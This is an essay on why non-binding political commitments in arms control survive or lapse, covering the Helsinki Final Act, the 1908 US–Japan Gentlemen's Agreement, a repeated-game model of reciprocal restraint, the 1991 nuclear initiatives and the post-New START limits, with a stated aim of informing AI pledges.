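# Why some non-binding arms control commitments last, and what AI pledges could take from them

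## What a political commitment is and how to tell whether it lasts

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies over their forces to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Much of it rests on treaties, which bind states in international law. Much of the rest consists of political commitments, which are promises between states that they intend to keep but do not intend to be legally binding. Governments have used such promises to withdraw nuclear weapons, announce military exercises in advance and restrict exports of missile technology. Some have lasted for decades with no court or penalty to enforce them, while others have collapsed within a few years. The reasons for this difference also matter for AI pledges, the public, legally non-binding promises that governments, AI companies and individual researchers now make about developing or using artificial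 intelligence.

### The intention test

A treaty and a political commitment can look alike on paper. International lawyers generally hold that an agreement is binding only if the parties intend it to be, as Oscar Schachter (1977) explained in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*. He wrote in response to the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe that 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. The text runs to sixty pages, and the signatories declared that they were determined to act on it. Yet near the end they asked Finland to send it to the UN Secretary-General as a document "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 requires members to register every treaty they make, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. By declaring the text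 ineligible, the signatories showed that they did not intend it to be a treaty.

They were this indirect because the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to saying outright that the Act was not a treaty. Governments are often reluctant to put this in writing. Eleven years later, the states at the Stockholm conference on military confidence-building were more direct and called their measures "politically binding". *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World* (Kartchner and Pitman, 2002) cites this phrase.

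When a text doesn't state whether it is legally binding, lawyers look for indirect evidence. Vague wording suggests that the states wanted to avoid legal effect, and so does a failure to register the text or print it in a national treaty series. These clues aren't conclusive. The UN Charter is binding even though it contains very general undertakings, and a "gentlemen's agreement" can be quite exact, like the one of 1946 that distributed the non-permanent seats on the Security Council by a fixed plan. The signatory's rank is also weak evidence, since heads of state make non-binding arrangements and junior officials can sign binding ones if authorized. Governments can disagree for decades about whether a document is binding. The US State Department published the Yalta agreement of 1945 among its executive agreements, then told Japan in 1956 that it was "simply a statement of common purposes".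 In 1969 a Soviet delegate still maintained that it laid down rights and obligations.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is now trying to clarify this. In 2026 its drafting committee provisionally adopted a definition, which the committee's chair presented in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). The agreement must be in writing, its participants must be states or international organisations, and it must not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. An express statement that a text does not bind is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. The committee kept the word "normally" because the rest of the text may contradict the statement. The definition excludes private entities, so it does not cover a company's AI pledge, even one worded much like a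 state's.

### What a breach brings

A state that breaks a political commitment owes no reparation, and its partners cannot take it to court. Schachter drew this conclusion from state practice. He found no sign that governments had ever demanded compensation by treating a non-binding agreement like a contract that either side may end at will but must keep until then, although that argument is logically possible.

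A state that makes a political commitment is not free to act as if it had promised nothing, even though the commitment is not legally binding. Within the government, the promise serves as an instruction to officials. Diplomats vote for the agreed distribution of UN seats, and ministries change national practice where the text calls for it. The promise also gives the other participants standing to complain. A state that has promised something about the treatment of its own citizens can no longer answer criticism by saying that the matter concerns nobody else. The commitment may even have some legal consequences. Schachter thought that if a government agreed to a distribution of seats and others relied on its word, a UN body might reasonably refuse to let it contest the resulting election.

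In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, told senators that certain undertakings the United States had given over the Sinai were not binding, but that it was not morally or politically free to ignore them. He said they engaged American good faith for as long as the circumstances that had produced them continued. That condition matters because the state that made the promise also judges whether circumstances have changed. Schachter set out what states may reasonably expect of one another, but wrote that whether those expectations are met is a question for empirical research.

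### Why states choose the form, and what it costs

The political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that governments often prefer informal agreements to treaties because informal agreements are weaker commitments. A treaty publicly stakes a state's reputation on keeping its word. An informal agreement is quicker to make, avoids ratification, attracts less notice and is easier to change or abandon, but each of these advantages makes the promise less credible.

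Treaties take longer to make than informal commitments, usually because more time goes into drafting them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. The SALT II treaty on strategic nuclear arms took seven, and the US Senate never approved it. The informal settlement of the Cuban missile crisis took days. Quick drafting can leave out important terms or make them vague. Kartchner and Pitman warned that a quick American–Russian deal on nuclear cuts might have no provisions for verification, the procedures others use to check compliance. Vague terms let each side interpret the text differently, often with no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

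American presidents are tempted to avoid ratification because a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. One of the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s cleared that threshold by a single vote. But an informal deal also deprives a government's partners of the evidence of sincerity that ratification would have given them. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* argues that a government that sincerely wants to cooperate may face one that would do better by cheating, and it cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. The effort of negotiating and ratifying a treaty helps to distinguish them, because a government that plans to cheat has less reason to make that effort.

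A political commitment leaves the legislature free to act differently. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the unratified SALT II treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Reagan administration argued about this for another year before the president publicly confirmed it. Lipson points out that neither Congress nor the courts had to follow the policy. Congress has also resisted the use of such commitments. In 1993 it barred presidents from cutting American forces in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with further legislation.

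Secrecy helped end the Cuban missile crisis. The United States let Moscow know that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey, and keeping this secret let it avoid appearing to make a concession. But breaking a promise that few people know about has few consequences. The disappointed side cannot easily win support for its complaint, and a later government may not feel bound by the promise.

SALT II also shows the drawback of easy exit. In December 1986 the United States exceeded the treaty's limits by putting one more bomber with cruise missiles into service, and justified this as a response to Soviet violations. It had no withdrawal procedure to follow, and Moscow had always known this. According to the legal scholar Guzman, states make their commitments less credible when they choose a non-binding form or leave out monitoring or dispute settlement, and he finds it puzzling that they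 make these choices so often.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats legal form, the substance of the promise and the machinery for reviewing it as separate choices. A non-binding text can be detailed and come with inspectors, and a treaty can lack both detail and monitoring. States that give up legal force can therefore try to recover some credibility by other means, such as regular review meetings or data exchanges. Whether legal form itself makes promises last longer is an empirical question.

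### Survival, observance and effect

People may mean different things when they say a commitment has lasted. A commitment survives if the arrangement still exists and its participants still meet or invoke it. Participants observe it if they do what the text says. It has an effect if they behave differently than they would have without it.

A state can easily observe a commitment that has no effect, because it can promise what it already meant to do. Raustiala mentions agreements that simply ratify the existing state of affairs. The Congressional Research Service, in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), judges that American–Soviet agreements in the Cold War rarely forced either side to alter its planned nuclear forces much, although the negotiations gave the two governments one of their few channels of communication. Conversely, a state may fall short of a demanding commitment and still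 do more than it would have done otherwise. Effect is the hardest of these measures to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the commitment.

A commitment can lapse in several ways. A participant may announce its exit. Treaties often set terms for exit, such as the six months' notice in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but a political commitment needs none. The text may expire, though participants sometimes keep following it. When an interim agreement on strategic missiles ran out in 1977, Washington and Moscow each announced that it would go on respecting the limits. Participants may also openly stop observing the text. According to Schachter, a breach ends the agreement only if its manner or scale confirms that the state has rejected it, so isolated violations do not end it. Finally, the agreement may fall into disuse, with each participant ignoring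 it and none objecting when others do.

Erosion is harder to date. The text and the meetings remain, but participants gradually depart from the text in practice, often because they reinterpret it. Eroded commitments still count as surviving, so anyone who judges political commitments by how many still exist will overrate them.

### The Gentlemen's Agreement of 1908

An early bargain over emigration is a convenient test of these measures because it had only two participants, produced official statistics and ended on a known date. In October 1906 the San Francisco school board ordered Asian children into a separate school. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to calm anti-Japanese feeling in California without humiliating Japan. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Gentlemen's Agreement*, the resulting exchange was fewer Japanese immigrants in return for desegregated schools.

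Japan would not sign a new treaty on the subject. According to a US Department of State memorandum, the two governments agreed by correspondence in 1907 and 1908 that Japan would issue no passports for the American mainland to labourers, except former residents and the parents, wives and children of residents. Japan did not object to exchanging monthly statistics on arrivals and departures, but it turned down other requests, including one that would have required a law from its own parliament. Secretary of State Elihu Root said that strict administrative measures might make legislation by Congress unnecessary.

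Japan carried out its side of the agreement through orders to its officials. Local authorities had to investigate applicants who called themselves students or merchants, and could give a returning labourer a passport only with a certificate from a Japanese consul. The terms were also easy to adjust. In March 1920 Japan stopped issuing passports to "picture brides", women who had married Japanese men in America after exchanging photographs. In *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Hanihara)*, Charles Evans Hughes (1924) described this as an additional undertaking that modified the original agreement.

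The agreement lasted about sixteen years, a little less than the "nearly two decades" Schachter gives it. Japan appears to have kept to it on male labourers. Between 1909 and 1923, 97,877 Japanese men entered the United States, including Hawaii, and 120,614 left. Over the same years, 38,833 more women arrived than left. The terms admitted wives, so the Japanese population of the mainland could grow from 72,157 in 1910 to 111,010 in 1920, mostly through births, while Japan kept its word. A Californian who had expected that population to shrink would have judged the agreement a failure.

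The agreement's effect is less certain. Japan already had a declared policy of refusing passports to labourers before Root made his proposals, so the agreement was not responsible for all of the restraint. Root complained that this earlier policy had failed, which suggests that the tighter controls had some effect. But the likely alternative in 1908 was exclusion by Congress rather than free movement, so the agreement's largest effect may have been on American conduct, because it helped to delay a discriminatory law for sixteen years.

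Congress returned to the idea in 1924. On 10 April the Japanese ambassador, Masanao Hanihara, wrote to Hughes restating the terms of the agreement and warning of "grave consequences" if the bill became law. Hughes confirmed the terms and sent both letters to the committee chairmen in Congress to clear up misunderstandings about the agreement, which was then sixteen years old. In response to the warning, Senator Reed of Pennsylvania, who had wanted to keep the agreement, came out for exclusion, and Senator Lodge refused to let a foreign power influence American legislation "by threat or compliment", as Time's *Gentlemen's Agreement* reported.

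The Immigration Act became law on 26 May 1924. Five days later, Ambassador Hanihara protested against Section 13(c), which excluded the Japanese by barring aliens who could not become citizens (*The Japanese Ambassador (Hanihara) to the Secretary of State*, 1924). Japan believed it had accepted sacrifices in return for an assurance that no such law would pass. The United States replied on 16 June, releasing Japan from its obligations from 1 July (printed in full in the newspaper report *U.S. Firm on Japanese Ban*, 1924).

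The agreement ended when the United States openly stopped observing it. Japan was entitled to complain but had no legal claim. A treaty might not have survived either, since under American law a later statute can override one, but senators would at least have voted on the promise before voting to break it.

Most political commitments in arms control have involved more states than this one, and several have no such clear final date. The main ones are these:

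| Arrangement | Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | 1975 | 35 states | Security, cooperation and human rights in Europe |
| Stockholm Document | 1986 | 35 states | Notice and inspection of military activities in Europe |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 7 states at the start | Exports of missiles and missile technology |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 1991 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Tactical nuclear weapons |
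| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 33 states at the start | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | 11 states at the start | Interception of weapons shipments |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, United Kingdom and United States, with the European Union | Iran's nuclear programme |

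## Reciprocal restraint and the nuclear initiatives of 1991

No court enforces a political commitment, so each participant has to find it worth keeping. When restraint is reciprocal, each side's depends on the other's, so a government that cheats risks losing its partner's restraint. That risk may be enough to make it keep its word. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, gives exact conditions for when it is enough.

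### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states have promised each other not to deploy a certain missile. In each period, say a year, each state either restrains itself or deploys. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff R. If both deploy, each gets P. If only one deploys, it gets T and the other gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. If they face this choice only once, each does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would have preferred R.

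Repetition changes the calculation because cheating now affects later payoffs. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. It reflects the government's patience and also the chance that the relationship will continue at all. Suppose that each state restrains itself until it discovers cheating and then deploys for ever. A state that keeps its promise gets R in every period, which is worth

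R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how much the cheat's payoff falls once its partner stops restraining itself. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.50, so a state keeps its promise if next year matters to it at least half as much as this year.

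All this assumes that the partner discovers the cheating before the next period begins. If it takes k periods, the cheat collects T in each of them and P from then on, which is worth

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).

Keeping the promise is still worth R/(1 − d). Multiplying by (1 − d) again, restraint holds if R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), which means

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Because d is less than 1, dᵏ shrinks as k grows, so states must be more patient to keep a promise when detection takes longer. With the same payoffs, the threshold for d rises from 0.50 when k is 1 to 0.71 when k is 2, 0.84 when k is 4 and 0.92 when k is 8. A state with a d of 0.9 keeps its word if others would detect cheating within six years, but cheats if detection would take seven. Inspections and data exchanges help sustain a promise by shortening k.

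### What the model leaves out

Under permanent retaliation, states punish a breach they have wrongly inferred as heavily as a real one. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the arrangement will more likely than not collapse within fourteen years, even if neither side ever cheats. A milder rule, under which both sides stop restraining themselves for a fixed number of periods and then start again, survives false alarms better but is less effective at deterring impatient governments. With the payoffs above, a punishment of two periods deters cheating only if d is at least 0.62, compared with 0.50 for permanent retaliation, and a punishment of one period deters it only if the future counts as much as the present.

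Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, uses a similar trade-off to explain why states so often choose weak commitments. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but a state that breaks an international agreement loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and its partner usually gains nothing from this. In the model above, the state that retaliates falls from R to P along with the cheat. A more credible agreement therefore increases the states' combined loss if one of them breaks it, so they sometimes accept less credibility to limit that loss.

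Countries can also struggle to agree on whether anyone has cheated. When the United States exceeded the SALT II limits in 1986, it blamed Soviet violations. Yet according to *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, both sides complied with the treaty until that year.

The model also leaves out domestic politics. It treats a state as one player with fixed payoffs, but elections replace governments and legislatures can overrule them. Congress ended the Gentlemen's Agreement in 1924 although Japan appears to have kept its promise about male labourers, whereas a state in the model would retaliate only against cheating.

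A third country causes different problems. If the United States and Russia limit their forces while China expands its own, mutual restraint becomes less attractive to Washington each year, even if Moscow never cheats. It is also hard to retaliate against only one rival, since missiles built in response to China threaten Russia too. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that agreements between Washington and Moscow alone are no longer adequate.

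Finally, the model assumes that both sides would like to cheat. If a state prefers to be without the weapon, R is larger than T, the threshold falls below zero, and the state restrains itself however little it cares about the future. An observer who sees only that two states gave up their weapons cannot tell whether they feared retaliation or no longer had a use for the weapons. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the 1991 initiatives, the largest reciprocal reduction of nuclear weapons so far.

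### The announcements of 1991 and 1992

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were four public announcements. President George H. W. Bush made two, in September 1991 and January 1992. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied to the first, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied to the second. The announcements mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield or at sea.

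Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, traces the American decision largely to the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Koch, a former American arms control official, writes that the coup made American officials doubt that Moscow reliably controlled its nuclear weapons. By September it also seemed likely that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would become independent and inherit the warheads on their territory. Short-range warheads were the greatest worry because the Soviet army had scattered them widely and they were small enough to move easily. A treaty would have been slow to take effect; START, which the two countries had signed that summer to limit long-range weapons, did not enter into force until December 1994.

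Bush announced his measures on 27 September 1991, only hours after telling Gorbachev and the main American allies. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, including about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 Lance missile warheads in Europe and another 400 warheads in the United States. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It later destroyed about half of these naval weapons and stored the rest. Bush also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. In October NATO added a cut in the American bombs stored in Europe, from about 1,400 to 700 according to press reports.

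Bush called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but he did not make his own cuts depend on them. The only parts of the plan that required Soviet cooperation were talks on matters such as warhead security and missile defence, and a formal agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

Gorbachev replied eight days later. An American delegation had flown to Moscow that day to argue for a positive response, and the Foreign Ministry handed it the text of the speech he was about to give. He promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles. The Soviet Union would put its air-defence warheads into central storage and destroy a "portion" of them. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships, submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroy "some" of them and store the rest. He also took 503 long-range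 missiles off alert and stopped nuclear tests for a year.

By the time of the second exchange, the Soviet Union no longer existed. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced cuts to strategic programmes. He ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and limited the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft. Yeltsin answered the next day, repeating Gorbachev's main promises and giving fractions where Gorbachev had been vague. Russia would destroy half of its air-defence warheads, half of its air-launched tactical weapons and a third of its sea-based ones. Yeltsin also ended production of two types of bomber and several cruise missiles.

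### What the two sides carried out

The US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch attributes most of this reduction to the initiatives and finds no other period in which the country cut its stockpile so much so quickly. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the two sides together withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

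It remains uncertain how far Russia carried this out, because the announcements included no verification. Neither side could inspect the other's storage sites or watch it dismantle warheads. In October 1991 the two governments agreed to exchange periodic reports. The first reports were detailed, but Russia's became less and less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped. Within a year or two of the announcements, there were serious concerns about whether Russia was doing all it had promised.

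The wording made these doubts hard to settle. Many American observers took "central storage" to mean that Russia would keep the warheads well away from the bases that might use them. Koch concludes that it probably meant a directorate of the defence ministry would control the warheads instead of the army, navy or air force. Russia could therefore leave a warhead close to its old unit and still claim to have kept the promise. In the model's terms, cheating could stay hidden for a very long time, and the two sides had not agreed on what would count as cheating.

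Both governments seem to have regarded the initiatives as firm political commitments at first, but by 2018 only the United States still did. Several Russian officials had denied that any political obligation remained, and many reportedly saw the initiatives as an unpleasant reminder of a time when their country was weak. The US Department of Defense still lists the initiatives as "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that are politically binding and non-verifiable, but on the Russian side they have largely fallen into disuse. The United States carried out the cuts it had announced, but nobody outside Russia can say how fully Russia carried out its own.

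The American participants whom Koch interviewed nevertheless considered the initiatives a success. They had been ready to make the cuts alone and had not expected Moscow to respond so quickly or so fully, so even partial Russian observance was a gain. They were judging their own work, and Koch does not know whether they still think so. The US Senate was less satisfied. When it approved New START in December 2010, it required the president to seek negotiations with Russia toward verifiable reductions in tactical weapons. Koch interprets this as a refusal to repeat the 1991 method.

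### Reciprocity or unwanted weapons

The sequence of events suggests that reciprocity worked. Gorbachev answered within eight days, and most of his measures on tactical weapons followed the American cuts and requests. Bush's announcement may also have helped Gorbachev carry out his own by making it easier to bring warheads back to Russia. Koch points out that the other Soviet republics might have refused to hand over warheads that would simply enlarge the Russian arsenal. They had more reason to agree if Moscow was going to destroy the warheads as its part of an exchange with the United States.

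But there is also much evidence that both governments were getting rid of weapons they no longer wanted. Senior American officers had been discussing cuts in shorter-range nuclear forces for some time, and several thought that advanced conventional weapons could now do many of the same jobs. European allies were increasingly unwilling to accept new ground-launched nuclear weapons. Earlier in September 1991, the Senate had voted against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush then cancelled.

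Several Soviet concessions gave up just as little. Gorbachev retired three ballistic-missile submarines and promised to go 1,000 warheads below the START ceiling, both of which Moscow had already planned. He took strategic bombers off alert, although they were not routinely on alert. Yeltsin faced a severe economic crisis and could not afford the programmes he ended.

In 1991 the United States preferred to make most of its cuts whatever Moscow did. That does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state would rather see both sides deploy than restrain itself alone. The Soviet side does not fit well either. By October 1991 Gorbachev's government had less than three months left, and a government so close to its end should give little weight to later retaliation. Moscow also had its own reasons to destroy the weapons, above all the danger that they would end up in newly independent states.

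When Russian observance came into doubt, the United States did not return its weapons to ships or to Europe, which suggests that the threat of retaliation had not been holding the arrangement together. In 2010 it eliminated the nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles it had kept in storage since 1991, and Koch is clear that this was not a reciprocal step.

The evidence therefore suggests that the two governments mostly gave up weapons they no longer wanted. This explains which weapons they gave up, and why American restraint continued without proof of Russian restraint. Reciprocity probably mattered more for how quickly and broadly the Soviet Union responded, and perhaps for the other republics' consent. Its effect on Russian conduct after about 1993 is very hard to detect.

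### Conditional offers that failed

Gorbachev's speech of October 1991 also contained two conditional offers. He would move the nuclear weapons of Soviet front-line air units into central storage if the United States did the same, which would have meant removing American bombs from Europe. He would also destroy all naval tactical weapons if Washington did. Both were old Soviet proposals that Moscow probably expected to fail, and they did. Yeltsin added others in January 1992, including an end to patrols by ballistic-missile submarines and the destruction of anti-satellite weapons. The United States accepted none of them. Bush's own conditional offer, on missiles with multiple warheads, led within a year to the START II treaty, which never entered into force.

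In 1991 and 1992, the promises that produced cuts were the ones each side was prepared to carry out anyway. The conditional ones concerned weapons that at least one side still valued. Governments attach conditions when they don't want to give something up for nothing, so conditional offers tend to involve harder cases, and their failure here doesn't show that the conditions caused it. Such offers have sometimes worked. The parallel American and Soviet statements about SALT limits held for several years, when both countries were already within those limits and neither was much concerned about a third nuclear power.

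Later attempts went badly even when one side was willing to act alone. President George W. Bush first planned to cut American strategic forces without a treaty requiring Russia to do the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, he put the cuts into a treaty, signed in 2002, only because Russia insisted. As START neared its end in late 2009, the Obama administration suggested that both countries make a brief political promise to stay within the treaty's limits. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could allow foreign inspectors into Russia. In 2013 Russia also rejected President Obama's proposal for further reductions, which left open whether the cuts in tactical weapons would need an agreement.

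A promise not to deploy a weapon first is worth little to governments that believe the other side has already deployed it, as Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles shows. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) warned in October 2018 that the treaty might collapse under mutual accusations of non-compliance. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after years of trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia then said that it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless American ones appeared there first. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed that Russia had already deployed the missile over which the treaty had broken down. In August 2025 the Russian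 foreign ministry announced that Moscow no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, and blamed American deployments.

### New START's limits after the treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It could be extended once, and the two governments did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In the last figures the two sides exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540.

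In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This reciprocal arrangement required no ratification or reductions, but it did not include inspections or the treaty's definitions of what to count.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a report by Axios that two envoys of President Trump, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had reached a handshake agreement with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi. Both countries would reportedly stay within the treaty's limits for six months while they began to discuss a new one. American officials denied that any such agreement existed, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Even if the envoys did agree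 to this, Russia would have little basis for holding the United States to a promise that the US government denies making.

Accounts of the American response to Putin's public offer also differ. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned it down. According to Lewis, Washington never formally answered, and the silence offended the Russians more than a refusal would have. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. China has repeatedly declined, citing its much smaller arsenal, and Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

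Russian statements became more resentful over the year. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use spare nuclear capacity, in an interview reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). On 5 August, when the reported six months would have ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in an interview that there was no dialogue with Washington and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally expressed regret that nobody had acted on the idea of keeping the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented*, 2026).

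Russia has nonetheless kept its offer open. In late November, Lewis described its position as a promise to observe the limits for as long as the United States does. By the end of September, DeCamp had found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. Both countries therefore appear to be observing the limits, though only Russia has publicly promised to do so. This is weak evidence that the promise has any effect, because both had fewer than 700 launchers when they last exchanged figures, and a few months is little time to expand a strategic force.

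It is also weak evidence of observance, at least for warheads. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers, but not the warheads on a missile. Lewis and Stein point out that an American submarine could go to sea with more warheads than before without Russia knowing. The United States could also reopen the launch tubes it disabled on its submarines to meet the treaty's limits, probably without much difficulty. Without agreed definitions, each government can decide for itself which weapons count. For example, Lewis says Putin treats Russia's Oreshnik missile as intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him.

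The delay formula suggests that, under a political commitment, a state could exceed 1,550 warheads for years before its rival was sure of it, whereas the rival would see new silos or bombers much sooner. Lewis proposes a pledge on launchers alone for this reason, and because the countries' launcher counts are closer together than their warhead counts. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. He estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it has loaded every silo. Each country would need to list the systems that count toward the limit, but inspections would not be necessary.

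Lewis concedes that the counting rules fit Chinese forces awkwardly, particularly the empty silos, and that a limit on launchers would not stop China from adding warheads. All three countries are already below 700, so the pledge would change nothing at first. Its effect would depend on whether it kept governments from ordering increases that are hard to cancel later. All three governments would have to make and keep the same promise, and Washington has yet to answer Moscow's simpler offer. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration the three presidents issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. In December, Kimball wrote that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

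## Review meetings and the Helsinki Final Act

The exchange of reports on the nuclear initiatives of 1991 did not last. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 had agreed to something more demanding, a review meeting at which participants would examine one another's record, and had set the city and year for it. That meeting led to others, and the series outlasted the Soviet Union, although in its first decade several governments imprisoned citizens who monitored their compliance.

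### The bargain of 1975

The Soviet Union originated the idea of a European security conference. In 1954, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a treaty that would have reduced the United States to an observer, and the Western powers rejected it. Moscow revived the idea in the 1960s and soon assured Washington of an invitation. According to Fry's *The Helsinki Process* (1993), the Soviet government wanted recognition of the post-war frontiers, influence in Western Europe through a structure outside the two alliances, and some control over its allies' dealings with the West. Moscow could not supply the technology and goods that Eastern Europe needed, so it risked letting its allies seek them from the West within a framework it had helped to design.

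NATO's reply of December 1969 added a subject Moscow had not asked for, the "freer movement of people, ideas and information". West European governments, especially West Germany's, wanted to make the line dividing the continent easier to cross. The United States cared less, and Henry Kissinger was prepared to trade away American positions at the conference for Soviet concessions elsewhere. He dismissed one part of the text as "Basket III crap", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*. In 1972 each superpower accepted the talks it liked less, with Moscow agreeing to negotiate on troop reductions in Europe and Washington agreeing to attend the conference.

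Delegates sorted their proposals into three baskets, apparently physical ones, and the chapters of the Act came to be called baskets too. The first basket contains ten principles for relations between states and provides for advance notice of large military exercises. The second covers trade, science and the environment. The third covers people and information, including divided families, marriages between citizens of different states, foreign journalists and cultural exchange.

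Moscow got its principle that frontiers are inviolable, but the text also allows states to change them peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible. The West got Principle VII, on human rights, which confirms individuals' right to "know and act upon" their rights. But Principle VI forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs. The Act gives all ten principles equal weight, so it doesn't settle whether a foreign government may complain about a political prisoner, and East and West argued about that for more than a decade.

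Moscow's reasons for accepting Principle VII are unclear. John Maresca, one of the American negotiators, thought junior Western diplomats had worn the Soviet side down by arguing over small differences between adjectives. The Soviet government apparently assumed that Western governments would soon forget concessions made at such a low level.

The final part of the bargain, the follow-up clause, called for a "thorough exchange of views" on how states were carrying out the Act, beginning at Belgrade in 1977, where states would decide on later meetings. Moscow had pressed for a permanent body. According to Valls, in *The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)*, Western governments offered regular meetings instead, which let them postpone the question of a body and gave them a way to monitor the commitments. The neutral states wanted follow-up because the two alliances had left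 them out of the talks on troop reductions, and further meetings would keep them involved.

### How a review worked

The Act contained almost nothing about how to run a review. Diplomats settled the procedure in Belgrade in the summer of 1977, in seven weeks of bargaining over a book of decisions they called the Yellow Book. The Soviet delegation wanted to talk about future promises and avoid past ones, a tactic US Senator Claiborne Pell called an attempt to "escape forward". The West got most of what it wanted. Under the Yellow Book, delegations would first examine the record and then consider new proposals. They could not adjourn until they had adopted a concluding document by consensus and fixed the time and place of the next meeting.

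The rule on adjournment helped the process survive. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a decision, including a decision to meet again. But the Belgrade meeting could not close until another had been scheduled, so a government that refused to schedule one would have prolonged the meeting and had to sit through more criticism.

A complaint began with private citizens or officials documenting a case at home, such as a family that could not get exit visas. A foreign delegation then raised it in a plenary session or working group. The accused government answered, usually by citing Principle VI or attacking the accuser's record. Delegations also turned complaints into proposals, such as shortening the wait for a visa, and bargained over which ones to put in the concluding document. At the next meeting, they could hold one another to these additions as well as to the Final Act.

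### Where the evidence came from

Communist governments presented the Act as a victory and printed it in full in their party newspapers, so their citizens learned what their rulers had signed. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to report on whether the Soviet Union was observing the Act. By early 1977 it had issued 19 reports on subjects such as religious freedom, national minorities and divided families. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 about 300 Czechoslovak citizens formed Charter 77, which compared their government's conduct with its own laws and its international promises.

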